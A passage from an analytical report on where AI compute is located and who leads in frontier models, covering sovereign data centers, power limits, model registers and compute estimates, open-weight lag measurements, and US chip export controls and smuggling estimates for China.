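| LUMI, Kajaani | Finland | European public bodies | AMD (American) |

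Stargate UAE has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt and is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. The partners aimed to open Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts in 2026. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. If each used 2,090 watts, as the GB200 does, those chips would use about 73 megawatts, or 1.5% of the campus's planned capacity. G42 and its American partners need many more chips to fill the rest, and the US government can attach conditions each time it approves a sale.

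This gives Washington a great deal of influence while the campus is growing. The Emirati government's influence will increase as chips arrive, because it could seize them or order the operators to serve particular customers. The American operators could then withdraw their staff and software, and without new chips the campus would be outdated within a few years. In a serious dispute, the Emirati government could probably keep using the hardware for a while but couldn't stay at the frontier with it.

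Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced the Munich project in November 2025 as a "sovereign" cloud for European industry, with up to 10,000 Nvidia chips. The site is in Germany and a German company operates it, so the US government would have no American operator from which to demand customers' data. Washington could still restrict exports of the next generation of chips. The project is also small. If every chip were a B200, it would have the computing power of 25,000 H100s, about 2% of Colossus 2. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about four months, even with no other customers using the chips.

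Public ownership doesn't remove the dependence on chips either. LUMI, a supercomputer funded by the European Union and a group of European countries, has 11,912 AMD processors. Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought in 2024 that a machine of this size might be a serious alternative to the commercial cloud. Its 8-bit performance is equivalent to only about 2,300 H100e, which is useful to researchers but far too small to train today's leading models.

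American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services, which typically keep data in the customer's country and give local staff more control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these can increase domestic control, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it. A government worried mainly about privacy might reasonably accept that dependence, but one that fears losing access to compute in a dispute with the United States has more reason to want a local operator and to stockpile chips.

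### Electricity and permits at the site

Control over a data center site is of little use without electricity. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, separates legal control of AI from the practical ability to run it, and notes that operators can install computing equipment much faster than utilities can expand a grid. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that developers can turn empty land into a working AI data center in less than two years, while a solar, wind or battery project typically takes about five years, including permits, and a transmission line about ten. Buyers of gas turbines face a backlog into the early 2030s.

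The shortage of grid capacity led AEP Ohio, a utility, to pause all new data center connections, which threatened Meta's Prometheus site. Meta then planned its own gas power plant beside the data center. It won approval for 400 megawatts and soon raised the plan to 700. At Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks it may have done to get faster approval. In both cases local limits changed how the company got its power but didn't stop it from building. A smaller developer might not be able to afford a power plant, so such limits could favor the richest companies.

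Projects outside the United States run into similar trouble. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays or cancellations, for 12% of the 775 projects they studied. The rate was 27% in Ireland and 25% in France and the Netherlands, where environmental rules were the usual problem. These rates may partly reflect better news coverage in those countries. A country with a very weak grid can also have a low rate because nobody tries to build there.

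Developers have announced far more capacity than they have built. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts proposed since early 2021. North America accounts for 80% of the power in the 2025 proposals, and developers of the largest projects, of several gigawatts each, intend to generate their own electricity off the grid. If all the proposed campuses were built, the American lead in hosting AI compute would probably grow. But developers who need new gas turbines face the same backlog as other buyers, so the announced total is a poor forecast of how much capacity will be built in the next few years.

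Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main limit on the largest sites. If the trend they found continues, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. A developer that couldn't get that much power in one place might spread a training run over several sites. Data would then have to travel between the sites quickly enough to keep the chips in use, and rankings of single sites would be less reliable for judging who can train the largest models.

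## Registers of AI models and their developers

Some studies list the organizations trying to build advanced AI, or the models they have produced, rather than measuring inputs such as researchers, chips, data and electricity.

### Surveys of projects aiming at general intelligence

The first such lists covered projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. For *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), tried to find every active project by searching technical surveys, the field's own journal and conference proceedings, and the web. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. For the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) also searched Crunchbase,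 a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 72 projects in 37 countries.

The field had hardly grown between 2017 and 2020. Using the new methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, 25 of which Baum had missed. Six of those had no public presence until later, so the team suggested that about six more projects might be hidden in 2020.

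Fitzgerald and colleagues' list of 72 projects gave little indication of who could reach the frontier because most were tiny. They put 53 in their two smallest size categories, for teams of up to about 15 full-time staff, and some were one person's hobby. Only four were large, with roughly 50 people or more: OpenAI, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The last two were academic brain research projects in Switzerland, and neither became a frontier developer. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a stand-in for the ability to build AGI, but warned that it could mislead because they had no good way to assess a project's talent, funding or computing power.

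The selection rule caused another problem. Deep learning projects qualified only if they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many others to survey one by one. The list lacks some companies that now lead in deep learning, including Alibaba, as well as Anthropic and Moonshot, which didn't exist yet.

In their survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project and only nine projects with military connections, most of which involved basic research. They used only public information, so they would have missed a secret program.

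### Epoch AI's register of notable models

Epoch AI keeps a register of models instead of projects, which avoids counting groups that have announced an ambition but built nothing. It contained 3,545 models in June 2026. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI uses the models that Epoch AI considers notable, 95 of which came out in 2025. The United States produced 50, China 30, South Korea five, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong one each. Companies produced 87 of the 95 alone and five with universities.

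OpenAI had the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Anthropic had seven and xAI five. DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and the South Korean company LG had four each, and Meta had three.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives the rule for selecting them. A model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
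- the best performance at the time on a recognized test
- comparable historical importance, or selection by Epoch AI's staff for another reason

"Notable" is therefore a much lower bar than "frontier", which Epoch AI reserves for models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. If the most expensive model so far had cost $500 million to train, one that cost $5 million would qualify as notable. A weather forecasting model can also qualify if it is the best at forecasting weather.

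Frequent releases also raise a developer's count. Epoch AI normally lists only the largest version of a model, but it adds other versions that are notable themselves. OpenAI had almost three times as many models as Anthropic (19 to seven), but that ratio doesn't measure how far ahead OpenAI was.

Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where one of its authors' institutions is based, so a model built jointly by researchers at Tsinghua and the University of Illinois would count once for China and once for the United States. The 50 American and 30 Chinese models may therefore be fewer than 80 different models. Offices abroad can also distort national totals. DeepMind is based in London, but Epoch AI's data on model capabilities list it as American, and Britain's total of one suggests that the AI Index does much the same.

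The number of notable models fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown. Stanford HAI took its data in February 2026, and Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models. The missing models are more likely to come from small developers, or from countries whose news Epoch AI follows less closely, than from OpenAI or Google.

### Estimating undisclosed training compute

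The register also records how much compute went into each model, which connects models to the chips discussed earlier. Developers often don't publish this figure. If they publish the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the amount of training text, anyone can estimate it with the formula

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires for each parameter and token. To predict the next token, a model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

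Meta disclosed both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is the same as the figure that Meta itself gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula should include only the parameters used. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. Including all 235 billion would make the estimate nearly 11 times too high.

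If the parameters are secret but the hardware isn't, there is another method. Epoch AI's *Estimation* illustrates it with ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that trained for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The leading American developers now often disclose neither. Epoch AI can then estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute and finds how much compute would normally produce the score in question. This assumes that the developer's methods are about as efficient as everyone else's. A developer whose methods needed only a third of the usual compute would appear to have used three times as much as it did. Such estimates are also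 useless for studying how compute affects test scores, since they already assume a relationship between the two, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such studies.

Epoch AI labels each entry by its uncertainty. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The entry for GPT-5 gives 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and is speculative, so the true figure could plausibly be from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27. At the low end, GPT-5 would have used less compute than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and at the high end, more than 50 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. An outside estimate this uncertain can't show whether a model is above a legal compute threshold.

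The register is most precise about the models that matter least for judging who leads. Epoch AI has "likely" estimates for several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, because their developers publish the details, but none for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How far followers trail

Analysts can score a secret model as long as outsiders can use it, so they measure the gap between developers with capability indexes such as the ECI. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about seven points.

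To turn scores into months, analysts look for the date when a closed model first reached the follower's level. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the rule as

lag = D − T,

where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had at least the same score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scores 151.6 on the ECI. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, which isn't quite enough. The first closed model above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, with 153.5. The lag is therefore five months.

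The measured lag can change a lot with a tiny difference in score. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on April 7, 2026, with a score of 149.9, just below GPT-5's, so it was eight months behind. Thirteen days later, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2, just above GPT-5, so its lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro and is only five months. The two Chinese models' scores are 0.3 points apart, and Epoch AI's interval for each is at least nine points wide. An increase in the average lag from three months to four is too small to establish that open models are falling further behind.

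The rule also makes followers look slightly closer than they are. Leaders improve in jumps, so the closed model that sets the date is usually better than the follower. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind by this rule, but it was still almost two points worse than the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro. The lag is also a poor guide to the gap between a follower and the best model available now. In June 2026 yaroslavvb used another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the same as GPT-5.4, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

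An index averages over many skills, and followers trail further in some than in others. In a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

The choice between public and private tests may matter even more. *How far behind are open models* compares the two and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the ECI, a measured lag of four months would mean a true lag of nearly eight. Developers can tune their models to public tests, or train on the questions by accident, and followers may gain more from this than leaders do. But private tests may overstate the gap. People who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese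 models, so that their questions stay secret, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

These open-weight lags also roughly measure how far China is behind the United States, because Chinese companies now release most of the strongest open models. By this measure, China was about three to five months behind in the second quarter of 2026, and perhaps considerably further behind on private tests. Chinese companies' lead in open models is fairly new. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it considered about as good as GPT-4, but it offers its 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a service.

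The lag between closed and open-weight models also gives governments a warning period. When a dangerous capability appears in a closed model, the developer can monitor users and cut them off. Some months later, anyone with enough chips may be able to run a similar open-weight model without supervision.

### Changes at the top

The company leading in closed models has changed often. The next table lists each release that put a new company in first place, based on Epoch AI's scores and the order in which the models were released.

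| Date | New leader | Company | ECI score | Margin over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | 0.2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 | 3.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 0.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 1.1 |

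OpenAI's o3 had led before Grok 4, so the lead changed six times in less than a year. Anthropic nearly took the lead on February 5, 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 beat the existing record, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day, and it scored 0.6 points higher.

Four of the six margins are about one point or less, far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these changes may not have happened and others may be missing. It is much safer to conclude that a few American companies were close together. Alibaba came within 1.6 points of the record in July 2025 with a version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, from January and April 2026, were each about six points behind the record at release.

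By late April 2026 OpenAI had extended its lead with GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Company | Model | Country | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | United States | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | China | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | China | 150.2 |
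| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | China | 149.9 |

The four American companies rank in the same order here as in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use at the end of 2025. The match may be partly luck, since Google, Anthropic and Meta are within two points of one another. The order is different in the count of notable models, where Alibaba was third with almost four times as many models as Meta. Alibaba's best model here is five points behind Meta's.

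The order had changed by mid-June, when Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index with Claude Fable 5. Chinese developers also kept releasing stronger models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. Their evidence is about usefulness, which can improve sharply once a model is good enough for a job, even if it remains just as far behind the leader.

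The lead changes about every two months, so knowing which company is first is of little use for policy. A safety rule that covered only the leader would have applied to three different companies at different times in the period covered by the first table. The group of companies within a few points of the lead has been more stable, and a rule could cover all of them.

### Models that never reach a register

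Epoch AI adds a model to its register only if there is reliable documentation that it exists. If a developer trains a model, uses it for its own research and never mentions it, the register will have no entry. Epoch AI lists some unreleased models that developers have announced, such as Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician from May 2026, but it has no ECI score for that system. Even for released models, outsiders can rarely check how the developer made them. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code, and only four had fully open-source code.

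Unreleased models can make the measured lag wrong in either direction. Suppose an American developer uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese follower releases its own after one month. If the lag between release dates is four months, the lag between the dates when the models were ready is

4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months.

If the follower waits longer than the leader, the true lag is shorter than the measured one. Followers would also appear to catch up if the leading companies began to wait longer. If that wait grew from three months to six and nothing else changed, the measured lag would drop from four months to one, although the followers would be no closer.

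The delay between a model's first internal use and its release matters more as AI systems take over AI research, because the developer can use the model for research before anyone outside has access. Public registers can show who sells the most capable model, but a government would need developers to report the models they use internally to learn who has the most capable one.

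## Trade restrictions as natural experiments

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy. The restrictions are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether cutting one input changes who leads, because they limit China's computing power much more than its supply of researchers or data. If computing power decides who leads, Chinese developers should have fallen further behind, unless they found other chips or learned to manage with fewer. The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones, but this doesn't settle whether computing power is decisive, because the restrictions have changed so often and so many restricted chips have reached China anyway.

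### American chip controls since 2022

The first rules, issued on October 7, 2022, barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the aim as holding back both the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, so slower links no longer exempted the H800 from the ban. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to meet the new limits.

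| Date | American action | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Lost the A100 and H100, but could buy the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits on chips | Lost the A800 and H800, but could buy the H20 |
| December 2024 | More controls on chipmaking equipment, and the first on HBM | Found it harder to make their own AI chips |
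| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with license requirements for many more countries | Little, since the Trump administration dropped the rule in May |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Lost the H20 |
| July 2025 | Reversal of the H20 restriction | Bought few, because Beijing restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 | Bought some, again within Beijing's limits |
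| November 2026 | Controls on remote access to chips in other countries | Can rent only small amounts of compute abroad without a license |

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The rule never took full effect, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts, but the law behind it remained in force. The government later sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including people working legally in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

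In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the rule that followed in January. Shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers, the chips needed independent testing, and exports couldn't reduce the supply for American buyers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that the rule includes no way to check the last condition.

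Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A statement to Congress in July 2026 still described H200 exports as minimal. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 25, which is 80,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each.

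Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. At the same prices, they would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, several times the quarter's sales. Either Nvidia hadn't recorded most of them as sold or the count is too high. On November 17, Nvidia announced it was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

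The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers will need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit is

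12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently on the premise that it didn't already have that authority.

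### How much compute China has

Customs and production records offer a check on the earlier ownership estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China has legally bought foreign chips equivalent to about 460,000 H100s. Almost half of that computing power comes from 1.5 million H20s, which together have the arithmetic power of only about 224,000 H100s. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $80,000 per H100 equivalent, roughly three times what other buyers paid for an H100. This comparison exaggerates China's disadvantage in serving users, because the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for that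 purpose. The controls therefore limited AI training in China more than deployment.

By a rough calculation, the controls may have left China with around 40% less compute than it would otherwise have had. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies had about 1.1 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025, and smuggling probably added another 660,000, for a total of about 1.8 million. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the controls. If China had obtained 15% of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, it would have had 3 million.

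However, some of this shortfall would probably have appeared anyway. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they might not have been able to afford 15% of the world's chips. China also turned down some of the chips it could have bought. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the second quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The US restriction explains the lack of sales for most of that quarter, but China's limits on purchases continued after the US eased its restriction.

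### Huawei's chips and their limits

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could be around 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

Two shortages hold it back. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's largest foundry, for its processors, and SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it has to print advanced chips with older equipment. Huawei also lacks HBM, because the controls of December 2024 cut off most of the foreign supply and Chinese memory makers are only starting to produce their own. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte of it. Nvidia's lead in output is the product of the two:

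11 × 9 ≈ 100,

which gives Huawei its 1%. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply, it would have 11 times as much in total, but its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

For 2026, the same method gives Huawei about 0.5%, well below Epoch AI's ceiling of 4%. Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM that year and nearly three times as much computing power per gigabyte. The difference between the estimates may come from foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the controls. If so, Huawei's output could stagnate or fall when the stockpile runs out, even as Chinese memory production grows.

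Huawei intends to overcome the processor shortage by stacking circuits vertically, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. The first AI chip to use this method won't arrive until 2030.

Huawei's Horinger site gives some idea of how much extra electricity lower-quality chips need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e, uses 170 megawatts for computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. That is about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with about 850 at Colossus 2. China can build power plants quickly, so the extra electricity is probably less of a problem than getting enough chips. Software is another difficulty. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips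 for training for at least the next few years.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling at both the exporting and receiving ends. On the export side, it adds up allegations in indictments and press investigations, which come to 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court.

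Some of the chips may never have reached China, and most smuggling probably never comes to light. In simplified form, the calculation is

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If half of the alleged chips reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total is

282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000 H100e.

This is close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for the export side. The total depends most on the detection rate, rising to 1.4 million at 10% and falling to about 180,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based its central figure of 25% partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is little evidence on how closely chip smuggling resembles either.

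On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for companies that import chips themselves. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. The method builds on work by CNAS (2025), an American think tank that found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

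Combining the two sides gives an estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some chips appear in both sets of reports, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of servers as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with substantial smuggling.

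### Compute in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips in data centers outside China. Nobody has a good estimate of how much they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount available from American cloud providers between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is apparently close to all the computing power those providers have left after serving American developers, which would leave almost nothing for the rest of the world. But even the lower figure is about equal to the central estimate for smuggling.

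According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, a recent study found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest the models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't legally sell in China. The finding fits earlier claims by US officials that DeepSeek and Moonshot used such chips. The study probably can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, since a Blackwell chip does the same arithmetic in any country.

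The US government can try to cut off access to rented chips, but it can't stop a smuggled chip from working. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that large Chinese companies relied considerably on renting.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model about as good as the leading American ones of a few months earlier. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, largely because DeepSeek had reported a training cost of only $5.6 million.

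DeepSeek published enough detail in its technical report to check the figures. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is less than a tenth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. Dividing the compute by the time gives a useful speed of about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. That is around 35% of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, though DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. This speed is plausible, so we don't need to assume that DeepSeek secretly used more chips for the run.

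The cost came from multiplying those hours by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.6 million.

DeepSeek stated that its reported cost for V3's final training run left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the hardware. At $25,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million. If the final run accounted for the same share of research compute as it did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (between about 10% and 23%), DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on research compute for V3. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000, which is misleading in the same way because R1 started from V3.

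V3 was also a poor test of the stricter 2023 controls, which were in force when it came out. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its links were slower, so DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or about 15%, for communication rather than computation. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rules were too weak to stop a well-run developer from training a strong model.

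It also shows that even a small cluster can be useful. The 2026 limit on remote access equals about 760 H100s, enough to repeat V3's training in about five months. The rule would still make it much harder to train a 2026 frontier model or to serve one to many users.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it said the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the leading closed models, partly because it was trained with less compute. This statement is fairly credible, since a company gains little by pointing out a weakness in its own product.

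eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that other Chinese technology leaders were similarly cautious in January 2026. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that OpenAI could devote a lot of compute to new research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. If he was right, the compute shortage affects experiments more than final training runs, and it could slow progress for years without preventing any particular model from being built.

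A Huawei executive claimed the opposite, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls. This is weak evidence because Huawei sells the chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses two more specific claims. One comes from a leaked transcript, attributed to Liang but unverified, about DeepSeek's computing resources and Huawei's systems. The other comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Meituan's claim is plausible in terms of chip numbers, since DeepSeek used less than a twentieth as many chips for V3. How often the cluster failed and how much of the work depended on Nvidia chips would still matter.

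### Delay or substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that their effects are delayed. Chinese companies bought chips while they could, and those chips last for years, so the shortage should get worse as they become outdated and American developers install newer ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

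The prices Chinese developers pay are the best evidence that they are short of chips. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, and buyers have no warranty and risk losing their supply. Developers would be unlikely to accept these terms if Huawei's chips were nearly as good and available in quantity. But the claim that the restrictions work "with a delay" is hard to test, because a delay can excuse almost any result. It would be much more convincing if its supporters gave a date by which the gap between Chinese and American models should widen. Huawei's small share of output and the new limits on renting suggest that some effect should be visible by 2028.

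Critics reply that the controls speed up China's search for substitutes. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argued that Chinese companies were still getting banned chips, and that Tencent had used better software to train a strong model on H20s. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article suggesting that the controls may have accelerated Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

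Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to measure this response in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted how often GitHub users copied, or "forked", one another's projects in the weeks around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among users associated with China, compared with 0.012 among users associated with the United States. They interpret this as a move toward open models, because nobody can cut off access to them.

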